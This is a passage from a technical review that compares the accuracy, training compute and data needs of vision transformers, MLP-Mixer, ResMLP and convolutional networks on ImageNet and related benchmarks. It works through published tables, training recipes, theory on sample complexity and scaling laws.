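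ViT-H/14 also scored higher than BiT-L on the other datasets. It scored 94.55% against 93.51% on CIFAR-100, a set of very small images in 100 classes, and 77.63% against 76.29% on VTAB. The VTAB lead is uncertain because BiT-L's score had a standard deviation of 1.70 points over three fine-tuning runs. ViT-H/14's lead shrinks from one point on ImageNet's original labels to 0.18 points on the ReaL labels, which is about 85 images. Beyer and colleagues had warned a few months earlier that scores at this level were becoming less meaningful, since several models already agreed with the ReaL labels more often than ImageNet's original labels did.

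So the gain in accuracy was small, and the claimed reduction in compute was more striking. The smaller ViT-L/16 scored 87.76% on ImageNet after 680 core-days of pre-training, about a fifteenth of what BiT-L needed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues write that it outperforms BiT-L on all tasks, which slightly overstates the results because the two tie on ReaL at 90.54% and ViT-L/16 is 0.01 points behind on VTAB. They also caution that pre-training compute depends on the training schedule, optimizer and other settings as well as the architecture.

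### MLP-Mixer and the NFNet row

Tolstikhin and colleagues wrote that they wanted to show that a simple MLP-based model was competitive, not to set a record. Their largest model, Mixer-H/14, reached 87.94% accuracy on ImageNet after pre-training on JFT-300M, 0.4 points above BiT-L and 0.6 below ViT-H/14. It processed 40 images per second on each core, compared with 15 for ViT-H/14.

The table below combines their results with those of Dosovitskiy and colleagues. All six models used JFT-300M, Noisy Student without its labels.

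| Model | Type | ImageNet | ReaL | VTAB | TPUv3-core-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | attention | 88.55 | 90.72 | 77.63 | 2,500 |
| ViT-L/16 | attention | 87.76 | 90.54 | 76.28 | 680 |
| Mixer-H/14 | MLP | 87.94 | 90.18 | 75.33 | 1,010 |
| BiT-L | convolution | 87.54 | 90.54 | 76.29 | 9,900 |
| Noisy Student | convolution | 88.4–88.5 | 90.55 | – | 12,300 |
| NFNet-F4+ | convolution | 89.2 | – | – | 1,860 |

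NFNet-F4+, in the last row, is a CNN that Brock and colleagues published in early 2021, a few months after ViT and before Mixer. It is 0.65 points more accurate on ImageNet than ViT-H/14, the best-scoring ViT, and took about a quarter less compute to pre-train. (The saving is about a fifth if ViT-H/14 took 2,300 core-days, the figure Tolstikhin and colleagues give.) Once trained, it processes 46 images per second, which is faster than Mixer-H/14. ViT's fourfold saving in compute was therefore over one especially compute-intensive ResNet, not over CNNs in general. ViT-L/16 still took by far the least compute to pre-train of any model in the table.

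Mixer's lead over BiT-L also depends on the benchmark. BiT-L is ahead by 0.36 points on ReaL and by about a point on VTAB. The rankings differ more among the models that Tolstikhin and colleagues list as pre-trained on the public ImageNet-21k. On ImageNet, BiT scores highest (85.39%), followed by ViT-L/16 (85.30%) and Mixer-L/16 (84.15%). The order is reversed on VTAB, where Mixer scores 74.95%, ViT 72.72% and BiT 70.64%.

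*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that ImageNet scores are better evidence of how models rank than of their absolute error rates, because models that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on other image datasets. That may be true of models spanning a decade of progress, but the ImageNet ranking clearly doesn't carry over to other datasets for these three networks, which are within 1.3 points of each other on ImageNet. The reversal also doesn't show that Mixer's design transfers better, since Mixer was pre-trained with stronger augmentation than BiT.

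### ResMLP on ImageNet-1k alone

Touvron and colleagues trained ResMLP on ImageNet-1k rather than private data for their main comparison. Most of their models took two days to train on eight GPUs, so other groups could repeat the work. The three sizes, S12, S24 and B24, reached 76.6%, 79.4% and 81.0% accuracy, respectively.

They compare these with RegNetY, a version of RegNet, and DeiT, which is ViT trained on ImageNet-1k alone with a long schedule and heavy augmentation. ResMLP-S24 uses 6.0 billion FLOPs per image. DeiT-S scored 79.8% with 4.6 billion and RegNetY-4GF scored 80.0% with 4.0 billion, so both were slightly more accurate with less arithmetic. The gap is wider among the largest models. ResMLP-B24 uses 23.0 billion FLOPs, while DeiT-B scored 81.8% with 17.5 billion and RegNetY-16GF scored 82.9% with 16.0 billion. Even RegNetY-8GF, at 81.7%, was more accurate than ResMLP-B24, with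 about a third of the arithmetic and more than twice the speed.

ResMLP-S24 used less memory than the convolutional network RegNetY-4GF, with a peak of 235 megabytes against 568. But Touvron and colleagues write that ResMLP's trade-off between accuracy, FLOPs and throughput is "not as good as convolutional networks or Transformers". They found it remarkable that a network with so few built-in assumptions about images came this close.

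Their paper also reports higher scores. ResMLP-B24/8, a version with 8-pixel patches, reached 83.6% when trained by distillation from RegNetY-16GF and 81.0% without a teacher. Since the teacher is a CNN, the extra 2.6 points are poor evidence of what a network can learn without convolution. The model also uses 100 billion FLOPs per image, about six times as many as its teacher.

### Recipes, baselines and image sizes

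Each row in these tables reflects both a network's architecture and how its designers trained it. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) treats a pre-trained network as a "model package" of architecture and trained weights, and points out that even fine-tuning every network with the same recipe cannot separate the effects of the two. The networks in the ViT table were not all fine-tuned with the same recipe.

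ViT-H/14 was trained for 14 passes over JFT-300M with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. BiT-L was trained for 40 passes with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. For fine-tuning, Dosovitskiy and colleagues searched over a few learning rates on most datasets. Kolesnikov and colleagues had deliberately used one fixed rule for BiT on every task, and they reported that heavier tuning would have raised BiT's scores.

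The models also used different image sizes on ImageNet: 518 pixels wide for ViT-H/14, 512 for ViT-L/16 and 480 for BiT-L. Both ViTs also used weights averaged over many fine-tuning steps. At 384 pixels and without averaging, ViT-H/14 scored 88.04% and ViT-L/16 scored 87.12%. Larger images and weight averaging therefore account for half of ViT-H/14's one-point lead over BiT-L, and without them ViT-L/16 falls behind BiT-L. The difference in image size was larger on VTAB, where ViT used 384 pixels for every task because it performed best at that size, while BiT's rule cropped images in small-image datasets to 128 pixels.

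The choice of baseline probably affected the compute figures most. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained ResNets with Adam, and the largest reached 87.22% at 384 pixels. According to Tolstikhin and colleagues, it took 1,780 core-days to train, less than a fifth of BiT-L's total, and its accuracy was only 0.3 points lower. ViT-L/16 has almost the same accuracy as this ResNet at the same image size. The ResNet took less than three times as much compute as ViT-L/16, whereas BiT-L took about fifteen times as much in the headline table. Most of the apparent saving came from replacing BiT-L's long training run. Estimating the rest fairly requires experiments that control compute across many model sizes.

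Brock and colleagues doubted even the ResNet baselines that Dosovitskiy and colleagues had trained themselves. They pre-trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on JFT-300M, fine-tuned it at 384 pixels and got 79.9%, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reported 77.54% for nearly the same network. Their run was somewhat longer (ten passes over the data instead of seven), but they blame the lower score on Adam and a large weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. Dosovitskiy and colleagues had compared optimizers and found SGD 0.7 points better than Adam for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but Adam 0.6 points better for a larger ResNet and better on average over five datasets. Choosing Adam was reasonable on that evidence. Five of the seven people who built BiT also worked on ViT, so the team got the lower score despite being familiar with ResNets.

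Weak baselines can just as easily make an MLP look better than ViT. When Touvron and colleagues fine-tuned ResMLP-S24 on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, it scored 97.9%, compared with the 89.5% they list for the original ViT-B/16. But DeiT-B, which has the same architecture as ViT-B/16 and a better training recipe, scored 98.4%. ResMLP also benefits from modern training. Under the 90-epoch recipe once standard for ResNets, ResMLP-S12's ImageNet accuracy drops from 76.6% to 69.2%. That loss is several times larger than any gap between ResMLP and the networks with similar compute requirements it was compared with.

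Researchers outside Google could not try a better training recipe on JFT-300M, but they could on ImageNet-21k. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ViT-L/16 and BiT scored within a tenth of a point of each other on ImageNet. ViT again needed less compute, at 230 core-days or fewer against BiT's 940. Measuring how the comparison changes with the amount of pretraining data requires experiments that deliberately vary that amount.

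### A validation set used as a test set

ImageNet's official test labels are not public, so researchers report accuracy on the validation images. The dataset's makers intended these images for choosing hyperparameters, which are settings, such as learning rate, chosen before training. Touvron and colleagues warn that a higher score may reflect a better choice of settings for these images rather than a better model.

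To check for overfitting, Touvron and colleagues tested ResMLP on ImageNet-V2, the set of newly collected images. S12, S24 and B24 scored 64.4%, 67.9% and 69.0%, which is 11.5 to 12.2 points lower than on the validation set. A drop of that size is normal for any classifier, so a sign of worse overfitting would be a larger drop than in other networks with equal validation accuracy. They plotted both scores for several families and judged that ResMLP overfits about as much as CNNs and transformers trained with the same procedure, or slightly more.

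The problem is clearest in the version with small patches, ResMLP-B24/8, which ties with ResMLP-B24 at 81.0% on the validation set but scores 0.4 points lower on ImageNet-V2. Distillation raises its accuracy by 2.6 points on the validation set and by 4.8 on ImageNet-V2. A network may lose more accuracy on ImageNet-V2 because its designers tuned it on the validation images, or because it is less accurate on photographs that differ slightly from its training images, and this check does not show which.

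Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much tuning on the test set inflates accuracy. They trained eight CNNs on CIFAR-10 with 30 random hyperparameter settings each, then picked each network's best setting once by accuracy on separate validation images and once by accuracy on the test images. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data. Picking on the test images inflated average accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 points and did not change the networks' ranking.

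They ran the same experiment on four other datasets, three of them for language, and the rankings barely changed as long as every model had the same privilege. When they gave it to only one model, 18 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset changed rank. The main danger is therefore uneven tuning, which is plausible when inventors spend months on their own network and copy the baselines' scores from older papers.

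Fregonara and colleagues did not test ImageNet, and they acknowledge that tuning by hand, where each result guides the next attempt, could inflate scores more than random search does. If the effect on ImageNet is of similar size, it is far too small to matter for ResMLP-B24's 1.9-point deficit against RegNetY-16GF, but close to the 0.22 points by which ViT-L/16 beat BiT-L. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reduced the risk of inflated scores for ViT by holding out 1% of the training images and using them to choose the learning rate for fine-tuning.

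## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

ViT is less accurate than BiT when both are trained on ImageNet-1k alone, about as accurate after training on ImageNet-21k, and more accurate after training on JFT-300M. This suggests that networks without convolution need more data, but the three datasets also differ in their images and labels. Training the same networks on random subsets of a single dataset better isolates the effect of the amount of data. The ViT and MLP-Mixer papers each report such an experiment on JFT-300M.

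### ViT on 1 million to 300 million images

Dosovitskiy and colleagues first pre-trained models on whole datasets, tuning weight decay and two other forms of regularization to help ViT on the smaller ones. They then fine-tuned each model on ImageNet-1k at 384 pixels. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent.

| Pre-training data | Images | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
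| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 73.38 | 77.91 | 76.53 | – |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 81.28 | 83.97 | 85.15 | 85.13 |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 80.73 | 84.15 | 87.12 | 88.04 |

When pre-trained on ImageNet-1k, ViT-L/16 does worse than the smaller ViT-B/16, and it does much better than ViT-B/16 only when pre-trained on JFT-300M. The Base models gain almost nothing from JFT-300M over ImageNet-21k, and ViT-B/32 even loses half a point. So the extra data helps only if the network is large enough to use it. However, the amount of training also changed with the dataset. Counting repeats, 300 passes over ImageNet-1k cover about 0.4 billion images, while even seven passes over JFT-300M cover 2.1 billion.

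For the second experiment, they trained ViTs and ResNets on random subsets of 9, 30 and 90 million images from JFT-300M and on the full dataset. They kept the best checkpoint of each run and scored it with their few-shot linear test on ImageNet. ViT-B/32, which runs slightly faster than ResNet-50, did much worse than it at 9 million images but better from 90 million upwards. The same was true of ViT-L/16 and a double-width ResNet-152. The ResNets did better on little data, but their accuracy levelled off sooner.

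ViT catches up with the ResNets somewhere between 9 and 90 million images, but that range is specific to this training recipe. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used the same settings for every subset and added no regularization for the small ones, because they wanted to measure the networks themselves. ViT overfits more than the ResNets on small subsets, so the lack of added regularization probably hurt it more at 9 million images. On the other hand, the ResNets may have been undertrained, as Brock and colleagues argued, which would make ViT look better at every size. The finding that ViT gains more than ResNets from additional data is much more certain than the number of images at which it catches up.

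### Mixer at equal training steps

Tolstikhin and colleagues trained networks on 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of JFT-300M and kept the length of training constant, with 233 passes over the smallest subset and 7 over the full dataset. Every network therefore processed about 2.1 billion images, counting repeats, and only the number of different images varied.

On the smallest subset, all the Mixers overfitted strongly, and BiT overfitted less. As the dataset grew, the two Large Mixers improved faster than BiT, and Mixer-L/16 kept improving after BiT had levelled off. An extra run on JFT-3B, with the same number of steps, extended the curve to about 3 billion images, too many for the network to complete even one pass. Tolstikhin and colleagues warn that the JFT-3B result is not strictly comparable, since that dataset has about 30,000 classes instead of 18,000.

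ViT also gained on BiT, but Mixer-L/16 gained on ViT-L/16 as well. Tolstikhin and colleagues speculate that attention leads to functions that fit real images less well than those Mixer learns. Their own list of paired models suggests a simpler explanation. These are ImageNet accuracies at 224 pixels:

| Pre-training data | Size | Mixer | ViT | ViT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | B/16 | 76.44 | 79.67 | 3.23 |
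| ImageNet-1k | L/16 | 71.76 | 76.11 | 4.35 |
| ImageNet-21k | B/16 | 80.64 | 84.59 | 3.95 |
| ImageNet-21k | L/16 | 82.89 | 84.46 | 1.57 |
| JFT-300M | L/16 | 84.82 | 85.63 | 0.81 |
| JFT-300M | H/14 | 86.32 | 86.65 | 0.33 |

At the Large size, ViT's lead over Mixer falls from 4.35 points to 0.81 with more training data. At the Base size, the lead grows between ImageNet-1k and ImageNet-21k, so Mixer does not always benefit more than ViT from extra data. The Large Mixer overfits on ImageNet-1k, where it scores 4.7 points below the Base Mixer. More data corrects that overfitting, and this alone would narrow the gap with ViT. The Base models' results also suggest that Mixer overfits on ImageNet-1k. Mixer-B/16 and ViT-B/16 reach very similar losses on the training images, so Mixer's 3.23-point deficit comes from generalizing less well to new images.

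ViT-B/16 scores 79.67% here. The original ViT paper reports 77.91% with the same training images and a larger image size for fine-tuning, but with less augmentation and regularization.

### What theory says about the gap

Sample complexity is the number of training examples that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) constructed a task on which the sample complexity of a fully connected network grows at least as fast as d², where d is the number of values in the input, while that of a convolutional network stays constant. They also trained both kinds of network with stochastic gradient descent, and the convolutional networks consistently did better.

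The proof relies on a symmetry. Rotating all the input vectors in the same way scrambles every image by mixing its pixels together, but a fully connected network that starts from suitably random weights and learns by gradient descent will do exactly as well as before. Its training therefore does not favour the real arrangement of pixels over any rotated one, and only examples can rule the others out. A convolutional network favours the real arrangement from the start, because the rotation would destroy the neighbourhoods that its filters cover.

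This comparison changes locality and weight sharing together. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, separated them by adding locally connected networks, which have small filters but learn different weights at each place. In their task an image consists of k patches of d numbers each, and the pattern that decides the label can appear in any patch. They proved these bounds, up to constant factors:

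| Network | Local | Shared weights | Examples needed | With k = 196, d = 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | yes | yes | at most k + d | 964 |
| Locally connected | yes | no | at least kd, at most k(k + d) | 150,528 to 188,944 |
| Fully connected | no | no | at least k²d | 29.5 million |

The last column uses the patch count and patch size of ViT-B/16. The constants are unknown, so only the growth from row to row is meaningful. In this column, weight sharing reduces the figure by a factor of about 156, and locality reduces it by another factor of about 156.

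Neither result covers ViT, Mixer or ResMLP, which are not fully connected in this sense. If a pattern that identifies the class fits inside one patch, all three process it with the same weights wherever it appears, so they have much of the CNN's advantage on a task like that of Lahoti and colleagues. The theory applies better to token mixing, where Mixer and ResMLP do not share weights across positions and ViT seems to learn to favour neighbouring patches only with enough data.

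The symmetry argument also holds only in part. A fully connected network would learn equally well if every image's pixels were shuffled in the same way across the whole image, but Mixer lost about 45% of its accuracy when trained on such images. ViT and Mixer are also pre-trained with Adam, which scales each weight's update separately and so breaks the rotation symmetry. The theorems make it plausible that networks with weaker assumptions need more images, but they cannot predict a crossover at 9 or 90 million images.

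### How far a training recipe can replace data

DeiT was an early test of how well a ViT could perform when trained on ImageNet-1k alone. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020) trained DeiT-B in 53 hours on eight GPUs, plus 20 hours of optional fine-tuning at a higher resolution. At 384 pixels it reached 83.1% accuracy, compared with 77.91% for the original ViT-B/16. The new training recipe thus added 5.2 points without extra images, while replacing ImageNet-1k with JFT-300M under the original recipe had added 6.2 points.

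The convolutional RegNetY-16GF, which is nearly the same size as DeiT-B, was only 1.1 points more accurate at 224 pixels when both were trained on the same 1.3 million images with the same augmentation.

Touvron, Cord and colleagues then used CNNs as teachers. They added a second learned token to the student and trained its output to match the teacher's top prediction, while training the class token's output to match the true label. The teacher's prediction can be a better target than the true label when augmentation crops an image. If a crop removes a small cat from the corner of an image labeled "cat", the teacher classifies what is left. Training on the teacher's top prediction without the extra token raised DeiT-B's accuracy from 81.8% to 83.0%, while training on the teacher's full set of scores gave no gain.

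The choice of teacher made a surprising difference:

| Teacher | Type | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | attention | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| RegNetY-4GF | convolution | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| RegNetY-8GF | convolution | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF | convolution | 82.9 | 83.1 |

The student learned more from RegNetY-8GF, a CNN, than from DeiT-B, although the two teachers are equally accurate. It also learned more from RegNetY-4GF than from DeiT-B, even though RegNetY-4GF is less accurate than the student was without a teacher. Touvron, Cord and colleagues think the student probably inherits some of the CNN's inductive bias. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if a teacher with a different architecture is more informative because it makes different mistakes.

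Touvron and colleagues trained ResMLP with the same RegNetY-16GF teacher, and distillation raised the accuracy of ResMLP-S12 from 76.6% to 77.8% and of ResMLP-S24 from 79.4% to 80.8%. The largest model, ResMLP-B24/8, gained the most, 2.6 points. Pre-training that model on ImageNet-21k instead raised its accuracy by 3.4 points, to 84.4%. Distillation from a convolutional teacher trained only on ImageNet-1k therefore gave about three quarters of the gain from pre-training on a dataset eleven times larger. Touvron and colleagues suggest that distillation may help by acting as extra regularization, which would explain why the largest model gained the most.

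*How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) is the most systematic study of training recipes. They pre-trained ViTs of several sizes with 28 combinations of settings: seven strengths of augmentation, two values of weight decay, and regularization that randomly drops parts of the network, switched on or off. The best models pre-trained on ImageNet-1k performed about as well as the same models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which is ten times larger, without the added augmentation and regularization. With the right settings and longer training, models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k matched or beat the original ViTs pre-trained on JFT-300M.

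These measures reduce the number of images needed to reach a given accuracy, but training takes about as much compute as it would with more images. Almost all of the measures improved accuracy on ImageNet-1k, but in a 30-pass run on ImageNet-21k, they hurt every model except the largest. When Steiner and colleagues extended the run to 300 passes, augmentation helped more of the models but still hurt the smaller ones.

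ImageNet accuracy also reflects only part of the effect of extra data. Steiner and colleagues compared 300 passes over ImageNet-1k with 30 passes over ImageNet-21k, which required the same amount of compute. The two gave similar accuracy on ImageNet, but the models trained on the larger dataset were clearly better on all three groups of VTAB tasks. A good training recipe is therefore a weaker substitute for data when the network has to transfer to other kinds of image. The study included no pure CNN, so its results don't show how much of the gain is specific to ViT; ResNets also improve under newer recipes.

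Chen and colleagues tried a different optimizer, sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, it finds the small change to the weights that would increase the loss most, then updates the weights to reduce the loss at that worse point. This favors weights whose loss stays low under small changes, and such weights tend to work better on new images. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (2021) applies the method to ViT and Mixer. The main result for ViT, given in the title, counts against the view that ViT needs either huge datasets or heavy augmentation to compete. But CNNs can use the method too. An NFNet trained with it scores 86.5%, which ties for the highest accuracy that Touvron and colleagues list for models trained only on ImageNet.

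### Small specialist datasets

A laboratory or a mapping agency may have only a few thousand labelled images, far fewer than ImageNet-1k, but it can download a pre-trained ViT, which greatly improves accuracy over training from scratch. Steiner and colleagues searched extensively for a way to train ViT from scratch on about 3,000 photographs of pets and never came near the accuracy of a fine-tuned model. On about 30,000 satellite images, an extensive search and a hundred times the compute brought the accuracy close to that of a fine-tuned model, but still below it. The practical question is whether CNNs keep their small-data advantage when both kinds of network start from pre-trained weights.

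Fiore and colleagues reported that CNNs had a large advantage in classifying single cells from LIVECell, a public microscopy dataset, and attributed it to convolution's local bias. Graemer and Di Caprio (2026), in *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification*, repeated the comparison with matched training and three random seeds per model. Trained from random weights, EfficientNet-B5 reached 88.0% and ViT-B/16 reached 87.8%. Pre-training raised them to 91.4% and 90.5%. The best transformer, a small ViT with 8-pixel patches, scored 91.3%, within 0.1 points of EfficientNet-B5. One fine-tuning setting taken from work on ordinary photographs lowered another transformer's score by 0.5 points, more than the gap between the two families' best models.

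Pre-training affected performance on LIVECell far more than architecture did. It helped the CNN slightly more than ViT-B/16, the opposite of what we would expect if ViT depended on it more. Three seeds are too few to establish that the best models perform equally well. LIVECell is also large for a microscopy dataset, which may be why ViT performed about as well as the CNN even when trained from random weights.

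Graemer and Di Caprio also distilled larger networks into a small CNN, EfficientNet-B0. A convolutional teacher added up to 1.5 points and a transformer teacher up to 1.4. A CNN already has convolution's assumptions built in, so distillation can produce gains as large as DeiT's for reasons other than passing on those assumptions. This doesn't explain why DeiT learned so little from a transformer teacher.

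Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas (2025) used much less data in *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation*. One of their tasks was to estimate the fundamental matrix, a 3-by-3 matrix that relates two camera views of the same scene, from pairs of driving images. They fine-tuned four pre-trained CNNs and three pre-trained ViTs on training sets of 32 to 2,166 pairs. With 2,166 pairs, the ViTs had errors of 0.14 to 0.19 and the CNNs 0.24 to 0.43. The most closely matched ViT and CNN, which both had about 87 million parameters and the same pre-training on images and text, had errors of 0.17 and 0.24 respectively.

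With 32 pairs, the ViTs' lead disappeared. A ResNet-101 had the lowest error, but the difference from the best ViT was not statistically significant. Model size may explain part of the change, since the larger of two ResNets with the same pre-training also did worse than the smaller one when data was scarce, and freezing the lower layers of a ViT improved its results. Kaya and colleagues passed the output of every backbone through two convolutional layers, so none of their ViT models is free of convolution.

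In remote sensing, how transformers compare with CNNs depends on which transformer is used. In *Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hurt, Bajkowski and colleagues (2025) trained eleven detectors, all from pre-trained weights, to find objects such as aircraft in satellite images. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found. The five transformers average 1.2, 3.2 and 0.4 points more than the six CNNs on the three datasets. These averages are calculated from the individual scores, because the transformer averages printed for the two larger datasets repeat those for the smallest. But two of the five transformers extract their features with a ResNet-50, which is a CNN, so it is more useful to compare detectors that share a detection method and differ only in the network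 that extracts the features.

| Dataset | Labelled objects | ResNeXt-101 (CNN) | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-S (CNN) | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RarePlanes | 25,000 | 67.5 | 52.9 | 57.4 | 81.7 |
| DOTA | 280,000 | 66.3 | 59.4 | 63.2 | 68.9 |
| xView | 1 million | 23.7 | 22.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 |

ResNeXt and ViT share one method, and ConvNeXt and Swin share another. ViT's deficit shrinks from 14.6 points to 1.7 as the number of labels grows. This may reflect the transformer's known need for more data, but ResNeXt was also pretrained on object detection, while ViT was pretrained only on ImageNet classification. All scores on xView are also low, which compresses the gaps. Swin and ConvNeXt both started from ImageNet-1k weights, and Swin's lead is largest on the smallest dataset. Because Swin has locality built in, this is consistent with the idea that locality helps when labels are few. The size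 of its lead is suspect, however, because Hurt and colleagues trained every CNN with stochastic gradient descent and every transformer with a variant of Adam.

None of these three studies includes an MLP network. The closest evidence is a table from Touvron and colleagues that compares ResMLP-S24, pre-trained on ImageNet-1k and then fine-tuned, with a ResNet-50. ResMLP leads by 1.7 points on Flowers-102, which has about 2,000 training images. It trails by 0.5 points on a dataset of cars and by 4.1 points on iNaturalist 2018, a much larger dataset of plants and animals. If a shortage of data were the main problem, ResMLP should have done worst against ResNet-50 on the flowers. The comparison is loose because ResMLP-S24 uses almost 50% more arithmetic than ResNet-50. A better-trained ResNet-50 in the same table comes within 0.3 points of ResMLP on the flowers and beats it by 3.2 points on the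 cars.

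## Comparisons at equal compute

Researchers have to train many sizes of each family on the same data to estimate how much compute it needs for a given accuracy. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained seven ResNets, six ViTs and five hybrids. They pre-trained all 18 on JFT-300M with the same optimizer, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1k and four smaller datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flowers-102 and a set of pet photographs.

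### ResNets, ViTs and hybrids on JFT-300M

The study measures training compute in exaFLOPs, or 10¹⁸ operations, and counts multiplications and additions separately. Training on an image takes about three times as many operations as classifying it, because training also requires computing the weight updates, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward calculation. ViT-B/16 needs 35.2 billion operations to classify an image, and seven passes over JFT-300M cover 2.12 billion images. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by three gives 224 exaFLOPs, which matches the published table.

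The table below pairs each ViT with a ResNet of nearly the same average accuracy on the five datasets. The suffix x2 or x3 means a ResNet has two or three times the usual number of channels.

| ViT | Accuracy | ExaFLOPs | ResNet | Accuracy | ExaFLOPs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/32 | 92.50 | 55 | 152 | 92.41 | 141 | 2.6 |
| B/16 | 94.08 | 224 | 152x2, 7 passes | 94.01 | 563 | 2.5 |
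| L/32 | 94.27 | 196 | 152x2, 14 passes | 94.24 | 1,126 | 5.7 |
| L/16, 7 passes | 95.12 | 783 | 200x3, 14 passes | 95.09 | 3,306 | 4.2 |

Dosovitskiy and colleagues report that Vision Transformers need two to four times less compute than ResNets to reach the same accuracy. The advantage is smaller on ImageNet alone, where the largest ResNet took 2.1 times the compute of ViT-L/16 trained for 14 epochs and scored almost the same. The smaller datasets raise the average ratio, especially Flowers-102, where ViT-B/32 scores 99.27% and ResNet-50 scores 94.26% with similar compute.

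On the ReaL labels for ImageNet, ViT's advantage disappears among the larger networks. ResNet-152x2 scores 89.69% after seven passes over the training data, while ViT-L/16 scores 89.43% with almost 40% more compute. Perhaps the ViTs learned more of the original annotators' habits, which don't improve a ReaL score. The "two to four times" figure is an average over five datasets.

Hybrids did best at small compute budgets. A ResNet-50 followed by ViT-B/32 matched the average accuracy of ViT-L/32 with 106 exaFLOPs instead of 196. But after 14 epochs, a plain ViT-L/16 averaged 95.44% with slightly less compute than its ResNet-50 hybrid, which averaged 95.36%. This surprised Dosovitskiy and colleagues, since one might expect convolution to help a ViT of any size.

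All seven CNNs in the study are ResNets, a 2015 design, with BiT's modifications. The study is good evidence that ViT takes less compute to train than those ResNets under that recipe, but it includes no newer CNN.

### Mixer at the same budgets

Tolstikhin and colleagues added Mixer to this comparison and measured compute in accelerator time. All the networks below were trained for 14 passes over JFT-300M and fine-tuned at 224 pixels. The two BiT models are ResNets trained with Adam, not the BiT-L model, which took more compute to train.

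| Model | ImageNet | ReaL | TPUv3-core-days | Images per second per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 85.63 | 89.16 | 650 | 280 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 84.82 | 88.48 | 450 | 419 |
| BiT-R152x2 | 83.34 | 88.90 | 580 | 356 |
| ViT-H/14 | 86.65 | 89.56 | 2,300 | 87 |
| Mixer-H/14 | 86.32 | 89.14 | 1,010 | 194 |
| BiT-R200x3 | 84.73 | 89.58 | 1,780 | 141 |

Mixer-H/14 is 0.33 percentage points less accurate than ViT-H/14 on ImageNet, but it runs 2.2 times faster and took less than half the compute to pre-train. Tolstikhin and colleagues conclude that small Mixer models are slightly less accurate than the best networks using the same compute, and that large Mixer models match them.

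The ResNets come last on ImageNet, but on ReaL, BiT-R200x3 ties with ViT-H/14 and beats Mixer-H/14. The image size also puts BiT-R200x3 at a disadvantage, since it loses 2.5 points on ImageNet going from 384 pixels to 224, while ViT-H/14 loses only 1.4.

### Scaling laws for ViT

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's error from its compute, size or data. The simplest is a power law, E = aC^(−b), where E is the error and C the compute. Taking logarithms gives log E = log a − b log C, so the law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^(−b), which would be 0.79 if, for example, b were 0.1.

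Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, trained ViTs with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images. The best error at each budget followed a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute, but flattened at both ends. They therefore fitted

```
E = a (C + d)^(-b) + c
```

The constant c is the error that remains no matter how much compute one adds. The constant d accounts for tiny networks doing better than the pure power law predicts, since even a trivial classifier gets some images right.

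A network stays on this curve only if its size, data and training length grow together. With 30 million images, ViT-L/16's error on a ten-shot ImageNet test never fell below 27%, however long it trained, but with more images it reached 19%. The smallest ViTs gained nothing from extra images. Large networks learned more from each image. On the same test, a Tiny ViT had to process nearly 100 times as many images as ViT-L/16 to reach the same error. The largest network, ViT-G/14, scored 90.45% on ImageNet after fine-tuning.

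Zhai and colleagues fitted their scaling law only to ViTs and warn that it may not hold for other model families, so these results do not show that ViTs scale better than CNNs.

The proportions of a network matter too. Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, worked out the best depth, width and MLP width for a given budget. For one dimension x, such as depth, and compute t, they model the error as

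```
f(x, t) = α x^(-a) + (β x^b + ξ) t^(-c) + ε
```

The first term falls as the network grows. The second rises with x, because a bigger network can process fewer images on the same budget. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives the best value:

```
x* = (α a t^c / (β b))^(1 / (a + b))
```

The best depth, width and MLP hidden width each grow as a power of compute. The fitted exponents were about 0.45 for depth, 0.22 for width and 0.6 for the MLP's hidden width, so the MLP's hidden width should grow fastest.

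SoViT-400m/14 has 428 million parameters, less than half as many as ViT-g/14, but it trained on 40 billion images instead of 16 billion (counting repeats). Training the two took about the same total compute. SoViT-400m/14 scored 90.3% on ImageNet, against 90.2% for ViT-g/14. At a lower, fixed amount of compute, choosing better proportions and size raised ten-shot accuracy from 76.6% to 78.5%. Since these choices can change accuracy by almost two points within one family, comparing different families at equal compute is fair only if each network is well designed for that amount of compute.

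### NFNets on JFT-4B

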